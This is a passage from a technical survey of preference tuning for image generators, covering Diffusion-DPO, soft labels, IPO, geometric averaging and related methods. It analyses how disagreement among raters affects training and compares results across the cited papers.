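The loss has slope σ(h) − 0.7, so it is lowest where σ(h) = 0.7, at a margin of h = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The table compares this loss with the loss when developers keep only the majority's label.

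| Margin in favour of A | Loss with all ten labels | Loss with the majority label only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 1.802 | 0.002 |

With all ten labels, a margin of 3 gives a higher loss than a margin of zero, because the three dissenting labels add more to the loss than the other seven remove. If training uses only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it would if all ten labels had agreed.

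Most pairs in Pick-a-Pic have only one label, so in practice the ten labels would belong to ten similar pairs, such as ten comparisons of a vivid image with a muted one. If the network treats these pairs alike, their margins should settle near 0.85. But a network with hundreds of millions of parameters can also learn to distinguish the pairs and widen all ten margins, including those of the three pairs whose labels contradict the rest.

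Trying to fit people's disagreements can lead to over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers tend to fit correctly labelled examples first and mislabelled ones later, and they argue that Diffusion-DPO turns the image generator into a kind of classifier. The gradient factor adds to this effect, since one contradictory pair with a margin of −3 has more than twice the combined weight of nine correctly ordered pairs with a margin of 3. Late in training, more of each update goes into fitting unusual or mistaken labels. The margins on the training pairs keep widening and the model moves further from the reference model, even though people's choices no longer justify the change. Some of that widening comes from denoising the losing image less accurately, even if three in ten people preferred it.

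To measure the damage from bad labels, Zhang and colleagues reversed a random share of the labels in Pick-a-Pic v2 before training with Diffusion-DPO. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ImageReward score fell from 0.16 to 0.05 when they reversed 10% of the labels, to 0.00 at 20% and to −0.05 at 30%. Reversing 20% removed about half of the gain from preference training. With SDXL, reversing 30% lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.66.

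Random reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction. Reversing 20% of labels turns a 70–30 vote into 62–38 and lowers the best margin from 0.85 to 0.49. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, real disagreement is less evenly spread, so the experiment shows more about careless mistakes than about differing tastes.

The paper's method reduces the weight of a pair when the model's prediction contradicts the label or keeps changing during training. This makes sense for mistaken clicks. But the paper deliberately uses "minority samples" to mean both mistakes and valid but unusual preferences, so the method also gives less weight to people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

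Even a model that fits the vote perfectly may not produce images in proportion to it. In the original DPO objective, a margin of h multiplies the ratio of the two images' probabilities by exp(h/β). If the reference model is equally likely to make A and B, the correct margin of 0.85 gives a 70–30 mix when β = 1, but when β = 0.1 the tuned model makes A about 4,800 times as often as B.

### How pooling two tastes can favour a compromise

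Suppose half of the users like vivid images, half like muted ones, and both groups find an image in between fairly good. Each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that group's own scores, but the training data mixes the two groups' choices.

| Image | Score from the first group | Score from the second group | Pooled score | Share of output when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.6% |
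| Muted | 0 | 2 | 0 | 14.6% |
| Middling | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 70.7% |

The first group picks the middling image over the vivid one with probability σ(1.2 − 2), or 0.31, and the second group with probability σ(1.2 − 0), or 0.77. The average is 0.54, and by symmetry the middling image also wins 54% of comparisons with the muted one. When the vivid and muted images are compared, each image wins half the time. A single set of scores fits all these rates exactly, with 0 for the vivid and muted images and ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16, for the middling one.

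That small lead has a large effect on the generator. If the reference model makes the three kinds of image equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal tuned model makes middling images exp(0.16/0.1), or about 5, times as often as either other kind. About 71% of its output is middling images, which are neither group's favourite.

The same choices could have come from a single group of people who barely cared, each giving the three images scores of 0, 0 and 0.16. For them, a middling image is a slight improvement and leaves no one worse off. For the two groups in the example, the tuned model's images have an average score of 1.14, whereas a model tuned for one group alone would score close to 2 with that group. No number of pooled labels is enough to tell these situations apart.

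The result follows from how the Bradley–Terry model combines people's choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the choices depend on something the data does not record, such as who made them, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, which here means an option's average win rate against all the alternatives. By contrast, *Differential Voting* (2026) notes that for a single pair in isolation, the best margin always favours the majority's choice.

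Majority choice can conflict with Borda count, which scores each image by its average win rate against the others. For example, 60% of people might rank three images vivid, middling, muted, while the other 40% rank them middling, muted, vivid. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, the vivid image wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. The middling image wins 40% against the vivid one and 100% against the muted one, for an average of 70%. The middling image therefore gets the highest Borda score, although most people prefer the vivid one.

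Whether a compromise is good depends on how much people like it and how they will use the images. A compromise makes sense for a poster that everyone will see, as long as both groups like it almost as much as their favourite. It makes less sense when the generator produces a new image for each user and could suit each of them separately. Some compromises may please nobody, such as an image halfway between a photograph and a line drawing.

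The result is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If both groups gave the middling image 0.8 instead of 1.2, its share of the output would fall from 71% to 9%. The generator would then mostly produce either vivid or muted images, and each user would get the style they dislike about 45% of the time.

The study of community representatives avoids the compromise by training a separate scorer for each of three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each organisation first collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, for example, wanted to show blind students in education and careers. One representative per organisation then rated AI-generated images. The scorers matched these ratings better than standard automatic scores did, but members of the same community can still disagree,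 and one representative speaks for all of them.

A forced choice also doesn't record whether the person would have been happy with the option they rejected. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this for text by asking 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three answers to 107 questions was acceptable. Three people judged each question's answers, and for 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of them. A system that keeps only the top answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

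Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several valid cultural viewpoints. The percentage alone does not establish that, since participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each answer independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, the figure would be about 80%. The finding does show that an answer can lose a comparison and still be acceptable. The Diffusion-DPO loss does not account for this, because it raises the denoising error on every losing image.

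### How often raters agree

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 image pairs from 40 prompts. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two researchers did so 71.2% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time. If a share p of people prefer one image, two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A 70–30 split therefore gives 58% agreement, and if every pair split people about 78 to 22, agreement would be about 65.3%.

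*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found higher agreement, 78.1%, but its test included easier comparisons. Agreement was 93.1% when people compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, which were clearly worse, and only 65.2% when they compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. The lower figure is close to that of Xu and colleagues, whose images all came from versions of Stable Diffusion. The lower figure is probably also the better guide to preference tuning, which often compares images from similar models.

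People have different backgrounds in different datasets, and most training pairs have only one judgment.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Judgments per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, first training set (Kirstain and colleagues) | 4,375 anonymous web users | 1 |
| ImageReward (Xu and colleagues) | Annotators from a labelling company, most with at least a college education | 1, checked by an inspector |
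| Human Preference Dataset v2 (Wu and colleagues) | 57 contractors, 32 women and 25 men, of whom 37 were aged 25 to 35; no specialist art training | 1 for training, 10 for testing |
| Multi-dimensional preference dataset (*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*) | 198 crowdworkers, including 28 quality inspectors | 3, averaged |

Wu and colleagues also point out that Pick-a-Pic is skewed toward a few prompts. Prompts that occur more than 50 times make up 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the examples. The people who wrote those prompts may therefore have a large influence on any model trained on the data.

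One response to disagreement is to collect more judgments and discard contested pairs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair in most of its new dataset. Annotators qualified by matching professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The reward model was then trained on pairs with agreement above 95%, along with choices that Midjourney users had made on Discord. The paper reports an average "convergence" of 76.5%, against 59.9% for the Human Preference Dataset v2. This is not the same measure as the 78.1% above. The filter removes mistakes and near-ties, but it also removes most pairs on which people have different tastes, so a reward model trained this way learns very little beyond what nearly everyone agrees on.

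Filtering prompts has a similar drawback. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024), raters judged only whether images matched their prompts. Agreement was fairly high, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.5 in all but one case (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some prompts were hard to judge because they were subjective, such as "a futuristic sculpture", or required special knowledge, such as what a bottle of the Scottish drink Irn-Bru looks like. Dropping the prompts with the most disagreement made the results more consistent but also removed some potentially meaningful prompts.

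People can disagree about individual images and still agree about which model is best. For *FestDPO*, 15 collaborators, lab members and friends of the researchers each rated 80 images from each of four models on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rank correlation between two raters was only 0.35 for match to the prompt and 0.32 for attractiveness. Yet all 15 gave the same model the highest average on both measures. Averaging over 80 images removed much of the disagreement, and the best model led by more than 0.4 points. The correlations may also understate agreement, because a five-point scale produces many ties. An evaluation can therefore rank models reliably even when its individual labels are poor training targets.

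### Drawing more comparisons from each label

Collecting several judgments for every pair is expensive. *Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) proposes PrefLens, which turns one human choice into many training comparisons. It creates a "local preference neighbourhood" of the winning image, a set of altered copies that keep the subject but look worse. It then pairs the original, as the winner, with each copy, as the loser.

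PrefLens makes 100 copies of each winning image and applies between 3 and 11 random changes to each copy. The changes include noise, colour shifts, warping, blur and removing part of the picture. Two reward models, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score, place each copy on a two-dimensional map. PrefLens drops copies within 0.5 of the original on this map, clusters the rest, and selects a varied subset from each cluster. The reasoning comes from a psychological theory of comparison that says differences are more informative when two things are otherwise alike.

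Bansal and colleagues applied this to 7,459 human-labelled pairs and trained with Diffusion-DPO. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the untuned model 50.1% of the time when trained on the original pairs and 69.2% when trained on the new ones, averaged over five automatic scores. For SDXL, the rate rose from 47.3% to 73.7%. Two of the five scores were also used in selecting the training pairs, but PickScore was not, and the new models still won about 70% of the time on it. The baselines may have been weak. Bansal and colleagues' own training run on Pick-a-Pic v2 reached 52.0% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, while another Diffusion-DPO model in the same comparison reached 56.9%.

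Three people also ranked images from the untuned model, the model trained on the original pairs and the PrefLens model. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, they put PrefLens first between 49% and 78% of the time, depending on the prompt set. Their rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.71, which, if there were no ties, means that two raters put about 86% of image pairs in the same order. They agreed much more closely than the raters in the FestDPO study, though ranking three images side by side is a different task from scoring each one.

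PrefLens mainly adds comparisons that people would agree on, such as a sharp image against a blurred copy. These can teach a model to avoid visible defects, but they add no evidence about whether people prefer vivid or muted colours. The person who made the original choice never saw the altered copies, and the method assumes that they would prefer the unaltered image. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that preferences vary between people and suggest that future versions could account for disagreement.

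The assumption also fails when the copies are too similar to the original. In one comparison, Bansal and colleagues made the losing images with AugMix, an existing method for altering images, and found many of them hard to distinguish from the winners. After training on these near-ties as if they were certain preferences, SDXL had a win rate of 20% against the untuned model.

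## Smoothing and regularising the preference signal

A soft label p̂ should be 0.7 if 70% of people would choose the winner, and 0.5 if the two images are equally popular. Diffusion-DPO in effect sets p̂ to 1 for every pair. Some alternatives use p̂ to set a pair's target margin, while others use it to set how much the pair influences training. These two approaches train the model quite differently on a pair with p̂ = 0.7.

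### Where soft labels come from

If several people judge the same pair, p̂ can be the share who chose the winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which introduced the term in work on language models, defines soft labels this way. In the fantasy illustration pair that Zhang and colleagues tested, 18 of 25 people chose the recorded loser, so it would become the winner with p̂ = 0.72. Even 25 votes give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.86.

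Having few voters also makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose people are evenly split on a pair and three of them vote. The result is 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 otherwise, so if the majority's choice becomes the winner, p̂ averages 0.75. With ten voters it still averages 0.62. A simple correction is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which lowers the three-voter average to 0.65.

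A reward model can supply soft labels without further human judgments. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the winner is p̂ = σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the reward model's scores for the winner and the loser. This gives a soft label for every pair, including the many in Pick-a-Pic that have only one judgment. But p̂ matches the true probability only if the scores are on the right scale. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of images unchanged but raises a p̂ of 0.7 to 0.84.

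Larger score gaps may go with more agreement among raters. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed 84.4% of the time when comparing images from VQ-Diffusion, an early generator, with real photographs, but only 65.3% of the time when comparing them with images from VQGAN+CLIP, another early generator. These are averages over many images, so they don't establish that the score gap for any one pair predicts how people would vote on it.

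For text, researchers can also ask a large language model which of two answers is better and compare the probabilities it assigns to "(1)" and "(2)". They usually ask again with the answers swapped and average the results, because these models tend to favour one position.

### Losses with a target margin

Conservative DPO counts the label as correct with probability p̂ and as reversed with probability 1 − p̂:

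L = −p̂ · log σ(h) − (1 − p̂) · log σ(−h)

This is the same as the average loss for a seven-to-three vote in the earlier example, with p̂ in place of the vote share. Its gradient factor is p̂ − σ(h). Training widens the margin when this factor is positive and narrows it when negative. The margin settles when the factor reaches zero, at σ(h) = p̂, which gives a margin of 0.85 for p̂ = 0.7 and 2.94 for p̂ = 0.95. With p̂ = 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO and the margin never settles.

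Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target differently. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace DPO's overfitting to the way the Bradley–Terry model turns win rates into scores. The score gap for a win rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99.1% therefore adds about as much to the gap as raising it from 50% to 70%. If one image wins every recorded comparison with another, the gap is infinite, and the optimal model never generates the losing image, whatever the value of β.

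Such perfect records are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer image A, three labels will all favour A about half the time. A single label always gives an observed win rate of 100% or 0%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that training a separate reward model gives some accidental protection, because a reward network never reaches the infinite scores needed to fit such data exactly. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward network.

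IPO avoids the problem by using the win rate itself as the reward. Since an average win rate lies between 0 and 1, the margin between two images under the best model can't exceed 1. For a recorded pair, the loss is

L_IPO = (h − ½)²

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives this form, in which β is already part of h. Some papers leave β out of the margin and write the target as 1/(2β). The target of ½ comes from counting each choice in both directions, with a target of 1 for the winner over the loser and 0 for the loser over the winner. The squared errors (h − 1)² and h² sum to 2(h − ½)² plus a constant.

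If everyone prefers A to B and the reference model makes them equally often, DPO ends with a model that makes only A. With IPO, the penalty for leaving the reference model still has an effect when the labels are unanimous. The final model makes A with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 62% when β = 1 and 99.3% when β = 0.1.

Plain IPO doesn't use soft labels. If a pair has ten labels split seven to three, the three opposing labels have a target of −½, and the best margin falls to 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. Conservative IPO uses the soft label to set that target directly:

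L = (h − (2p̂ − 1)/2)²

The original evidence for IPO comes from very small problems with no images or text. In one, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues labelled each pair of three options once, with one option preferred to both others. DPO learned to always choose that option at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong.

IPO has not had much advantage on image models. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX with IPO and with Diffusion-DPO. On the HPSv2 test prompts, the median PickScores differed by 0.01 for each model. However, both methods used the same settings, and a β that suits one loss may not suit the other.

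### Geometric averaging

Geometric averaging replaces the winner's probability with a blend of both images' probabilities, weighted by p̂: p(x^w)^p̂ · p(x^l)^(1−p̂). It replaces the loser's probability with the same blend but swaps the weights. It makes the same substitutions for the reference model's probabilities.

Let a be the log-ratio of the tuned and reference probabilities for the winner, and b the same quantity for the loser. In ordinary DPO, the margin is β(a − b). After blending, the winner's log-ratio becomes p̂a + (1 − p̂)b and the loser's becomes (1 − p̂)a + p̂b. Their difference is (2p̂ − 1)(a − b), so the loss is

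L_geo = −log σ((2p̂ − 1) · h)

and its gradient factor is (2p̂ − 1) · σ(−(2p̂ − 1)h). For p̂ = 0.7, the multiplier 2p̂ − 1 is 0.4. The table compares the gradient factors of the five losses on this pair. The IPO losses are squared errors, so their values are on a different scale from the others, but the sign and the point where each reaches zero are comparable.

| Margin h | DPO | Conservative DPO | IPO | Conservative IPO | Geometric-averaged DPO |
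|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.70 | −1.30 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −5.00 | −5.60 | 0.09 |

Conservative DPO and geometric-averaged DPO start with the same push of 0.20 on the margin. Under conservative DPO, the push falls to zero at a margin of 0.85 and reverses beyond it. Geometric averaging keeps pushing the margin up, and past a margin of about 2 it pushes harder than ordinary DPO, because its loss multiplies the margin by 0.4 and so flattens out more slowly. Geometric averaging slows the growth of a doubtful pair's margin, but only the end of training or conflicting evidence from other pairs can limit that growth.

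The two losses also differ when p̂ = 0.5. Geometric averaging ignores such a pair, while conservative DPO pulls its margin back to zero whenever training on other pairs has moved it. A margin of zero keeps the ratio between the two answers' probabilities the same as in the reference model, which is optimal under the original DPO objective if people really have no preference. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that the pull towards zero is wasted effort because it forces two equally good answers to be equally likely, but this is not quite right, since the reference model may not have given them equal probabilities.

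### The evidence for geometric averaging

The paper supports geometric averaging with a synthetic bandit problem, in which a model repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of 100 options whose true reward rises linearly along the list. The researchers drew 500,000 training examples from a distribution with two peaks, near options 20 and 70, and labelled pairs of them using the Bradley–Terry model. They fitted rewards with ordinary, conservative and geometric-averaged DPO, then calculated the choices the best model would make under each set of rewards.

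Conservative DPO fitted the preference data accurately, but its most likely choice was in the low-reward region, which held many of the training examples. Ordinary DPO and geometric averaging moved probability towards the high-reward options. The paper calls this an objective mismatch. When a language model always picks its most likely next word, its output depends on where the distribution peaks, so an accurate fit can produce worse text than an exaggerated one.

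This argument is weaker for image models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and doesn't search for its most likely image, so a peak in the wrong place matters less. If the accurate fit favours high-scoring options too weakly, developers can lower β instead. The experiment gives a reason to prefer geometric averaging to conservative DPO, but ordinary DPO also avoided the low-reward peak.

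All the paper's other tests used language models. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on summaries, conversations and plans for everyday tasks. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer beat PaLM 2-L's.

| Training loss | Summaries | Helpful conversations | Harmless conversations | Everyday plans |
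|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 17.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Geometric-averaged DPO | 19.3% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 91.1% | 80.4% | 56.2% |
| Conservative IPO | 19.7% | 90.2% | 81.9% | 55.2% |

Geometric averaging improved on DPO by about two or three percentage points in each case. Its difference from conservative DPO was largest on plans, where many soft labels fell between 0.7 and 0.9. Against GPT-4's plans, the rates were 72.4% for geometric averaging, 66.2% for DPO and 35.7% for conservative DPO. IPO did best on conversations but very badly on plans. A combination of geometric averaging and IPO, which weights each squared error by (2p̂ − 1)², beat plain IPO on all four tasks.

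Conservative DPO was nevertheless the best of the three DPO losses at predicting which answer the labelling model would prefer, so a method can model preferences better and still generate worse answers. Ordinary DPO classified 94% of pairs correctly when they resembled the training data, but only 62% to 66% when the answers came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

PaLM 2-L both made the labels and judged the results, so a model that learned its preferences would score well. Nearly all the soft labels for the usual datasets were above 0.95, so the researchers also had to construct new pairs. They left tests with human votes to future work.

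### SmPO-Diffusion's soft labels

SmPO-Diffusion, the method that Lu and colleagues published in 2025, brings geometric averaging to image models. It has no repeated votes to work with, so it uses PickScore. PickScore scores both images in every pair in Pick-a-Pic v2, and the image with the higher score becomes the winner, even if the person chose the other one. In the earlier test on held-out choices, PickScore matched users about 70% of the time, so this step probably reverses a good many human labels. The method then rescales all the scores:

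r′ = (r − r_max) / (r_max − r_min)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest scores in the whole dataset, so every rescaled score lies between −1 and 0. A softmax turns the two rescaled scores into a soft label:

p̂ = exp(r′_w) / (exp(r′_w) + exp(r′_l)) = σ(Δ), where Δ = r′_w − r′_l

The blending step gives the winner and loser exponents of α and γ − α in place of p̂ and 1 − p̂. (This α has nothing to do with the signal share α_t.) Repeating the algebra for geometric averaging multiplies the margin by α − (γ − α), or 2α − γ. Lu and colleagues set α/γ equal to p̂, so the multiplier is

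γ(2p̂ − 1) = γ · (2σ(Δ) − 1) = γ · tanh(Δ/2)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With γ = 1, the loss is the geometric-averaged loss above. SmPO-Diffusion uses γ = 10, which gives these values:

| Rescaled gap Δ | Soft label p̂ | Multiplier | Gradient factor at h = 0 | Gradient factor at h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
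| 0.2 | 0.550 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 4.62 | 2.31 | 0.05 |

The gap is at most 1, so p̂ is at most 0.73 and the multiplier is at most about 4.6. The multiplier passes 1 at a gap of about 0.2. At the start of training, SmPO-Diffusion therefore gives less weight than ordinary DPO to doubtful preferences, where the gap is smaller than this, and more weight to clear ones.

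Multiplying the margin has the same effect as multiplying β for that pair. With β = 2,000, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the effective β ranges from 0 to about 9,200. A larger β strengthens the first updates but makes the gradient factor shrink sooner. At a margin of 1, the factor is 0.05 for the clearest pair and 0.11 for the nearly tied pair with a gap of 0.05. If training continued for long enough on these pairs alone, the nearly tied pair would end up with the wider margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the clearest pair should have the wider margin, so the method relies on training ending early.

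The soft labels are also not real probabilities. Suppose a reward model's raw scores fit the Bradley–Terry model and span 12 points across the dataset. A gap of 1 point then means that the winner has a 73% chance of being chosen, but rescaling shrinks the gap to 0.083, which gives a p̂ of 0.52. A gap of 6 points, which means near certainty, gives a p̂ of only 0.62. Since r_max and r_min each come from a single image, one unusually bad image could shrink the gaps for every pair.

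Geometric averaging can tolerate this because it uses p̂ only as a weight, and a larger γ can make up for gaps that are too small. Conservative DPO could not, because with the same soft labels its target margin would be Δ, which is at most 1 even when everyone prefers the same image.

### Ties and missing constants

When p̂ = 0.5, the multiplier is zero, so the gradient is zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the model does. Lu and colleagues mistakenly write that the loss approaches zero when preferences are similar, and the work on geometric averaging makes the same claim. The mistake doesn't affect training, since only the gradient changes the model, but it matters for anyone reading a training curve. A batch of near-ties has an average loss of about 0.69 and barely changes the model, while a batch of well-learned clear pairs has a loss close to zero.

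The derivation also omits two normalising terms. A product of powers of probabilities must be divided by the sum of all such products to become a probability. In the original derivation of DPO, the normalising term Z(c) is the same for both images and cancels exactly. Here the winner's and loser's blends have separate terms, and both depend on the model being trained. They are too hard to compute, so both SmPO-Diffusion and the earlier language-model method treat them as constants and drop them.

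The remaining loss doesn't follow strictly from the smoothed distributions. It is easier to defend as a direct choice to use Diffusion-DPO with a different β for each pair, set by the score gap. The case for that choice depends on the experimental results.

### Tests of γ and of the reward model

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding smoothing to a version that already used inversion and renoising raised the median PickScore from 21.87 to 22.08 and ImageReward from 0.78 to 0.89. The smoothed version also uses PickScore to choose the winners, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new labels from the effect of weighting them.

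Lu and colleagues also varied γ and β. They suggest that a small γ makes training insensitive to score gaps, while a large one causes over-optimisation of the reward model. They say that a small β lets the model optimise the reward too freely, while a large one restrains it too much. But γ and β enter the final loss only as a product, so raising either has the same effect on the loss. The table orders their runs by that product.

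| γ | β | γ × β | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 21.71 | 28.50 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 21.94 | 28.57 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 21.98 | 28.69 | 0.831 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 21.95 | 29.13 | 0.850 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 21.96 | 29.27 | 0.854 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 21.90 | 29.12 | 0.831 |

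The scores peak at a product of 20,000 and fall on both sides, more steeply below than above. The two runs with a product of 10,000 have the same loss and similar PickScores. Their ImageReward scores differ more, perhaps because the paper's rule doubles the learning rate when β is halved. A larger product makes each pair's gradient fade sooner, so the decline at the high end is more likely due to too much restraint than to over-optimisation.

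The run with γ = 2 did worse than the version without smoothing. Its multiplier never exceeds 0.92, so every pair has less weight than in ordinary DPO, at least at first. In this test, smoothing helped only when γ was large enough to strengthen the clear pairs as well as weaken the doubtful ones. The same thing happened with geometric averaging for text, where the best β on the planning task was 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

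Another experiment replaced PickScore with other automatic scores. Each row of the next table is a separate training run, named after the score that supplied its labels.

| Source of the soft labels | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 | 5.831 | 37.19 |
| HPSv2.1 | 21.87 | 29.50 | 0.889 | 5.790 | 36.81 |
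| ImageReward | 21.77 | 28.98 | 0.864 | 5.766 | 36.71 |
| Aesthetic score | 22.01 | 29.26 | 0.832 | 5.958 | 36.16 |
| CLIP score | 21.78 | 28.77 | 0.843 | 5.759 | 37.08 |

In three of the five columns, the best result came from training on the same score used for evaluation. The clearest trade-off is with the aesthetic score, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Training on it gave the highest aesthetic scores but the weakest match to the prompt. Even with smoothing, choosing a reward model means choosing which qualities to favour.

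Lu and colleagues describe PickScore's labels as a cleaned version of Pick-a-Pic. That description is reasonable when the labels correct careless clicks, but when users differ in taste, the labels replace an individual's choice with an estimate of what the average user would have picked.

### Changing β during training

PNAPO, the 2026 method for rectified-flow models in the comparison with IPO above, changes β both from pair to pair and over time. (It also stores the noise that produced each image.) The research team generated two images for each of 20,000 prompts and used HPSv2.1 to pick the winner and measure the score gap δ. The strength of the penalty at training step n is

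β · f(δ) · g(n), where f(δ) = 2σ(δ) − 1

The function f is tanh(δ/2), as in SmPO-Diffusion, but without the rescaling or the factor γ. It is 0 for a tie, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.91 for a gap of 3. Because f never exceeds 1, no pair gets a higher β than in ordinary DPO. The function g equals 1 for the first 1,000 steps, falls to 0.5 over the next 1,000 and stays there.

Lu and colleagues introduced g because a fixed penalty increasingly restricts the model as training goes on. Halving β reduces both the margin and the coefficient in front of the gradient. For a pair that has reached a margin of 3, this nearly doubles the update, from 0.047 to 0.091 times the original β. For a pair still at zero, it halves the update. Lu and colleagues say that a higher β gives smaller updates whenever the margin is positive, but this is true only above a margin of about 1.3, below which raising β still makes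 the update larger. The schedule therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly and less to those it is still learning.

On FLUX, f had a much larger effect than g. All four runs in the table used images and winners from the same dataset, so unlike the SmPO-Diffusion test, this one isolates the effect of the weighting.

| Penalty | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
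|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 23.06 | 31.08 | 1.201 |
| Varies with training step only | 23.09 | 31.13 | 1.205 |
| Varies with score gap only | 23.16 | 31.66 | 1.212 |
| Varies with both | 23.19 | 31.71 | 1.217 |

Starting to lower β at step 500 was too early, and PickScore fell to 23.01, below the result for a fixed β. Starting at step 1,000 gave scores between 23.16 and 23.19, whether the decline ended at step 1,500 or 4,000. Most of the improvement on HPSv2.1 is hard to interpret, because the gaps also came from HPSv2.1. But PickScore rose too, and using PickScore for the labels gave nearly the same results.

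### Varying how strongly people feel

MixDPO needs neither votes nor a reward model. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, start from the idea, long established in economics, that people who agree about which option is better may still differ in how sharply they distinguish between them. Some will choose the better option nearly every time, and others only slightly more often than not. The method represents this by drawing β from a probability distribution and averaging the predicted chance of a win before taking the logarithm:

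L = −log E_β[σ(β · d)]

Here d is the margin before multiplication by β. Training fits the shape of the distribution along with the model. All pairs share the same distribution, so MixDPO does not give individual pairs their own soft labels.

As a simplified example, suppose preference strength is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 times its average. For a pair with an average margin of 3, the predicted chance of a win is (σ(0.6) + σ(5.4))/2, or 82%, compared with 95% in ordinary DPO. If the label contradicts the model, so that the margin is −3, the gradient factor is 0.15 instead of 0.95. A weak preference can explain the surprising label, so the label changes the model less. This protects training from labelling mistakes, but it would also reduce the influence of someone with a strong and unusual taste.

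Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO only on language models. On PRISM, a collection of preferences from more than 1,500 people with varied backgrounds, Pythia-2.8B's win rate over a supervised baseline was 51.1% with DPO and 59.6% or 62.3% with MixDPO, depending on the type of distribution. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where preferences seem more uniform, one distribution raised the win rate from 69.3% to 71.7% and the other lowered it to 58.2%. Imai and colleagues suggest that the learned distribution shrinks to a single value when people's preferences are alike. MixDPO should then have behaved much like DPO on this data, so the shrinkage doesn't explain the 11-point drop.

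The paper acknowledges that the method covers differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. Because β is always positive, it affects how consistently people choose the better image but cannot change which image is better.

### Indifference or division

A reward model trained on pooled choices cannot distinguish indifference from an even split between opposing tastes, so smoothing gives a pair the same low weight in both cases. This loses little when people are indifferent, but when they are divided, it leaves information about two real tastes unused.

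Personal taste is a common cause of disagreement about text as well. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted 100 contested comparisons from each of two language-model datasets by cause. Some disagreements were about format or when a model should refuse a request, and others were about taste. The original release of one dataset, HelpSteer2, left out the high-disagreement examples, so it showed much less disagreement than the raters had expressed.

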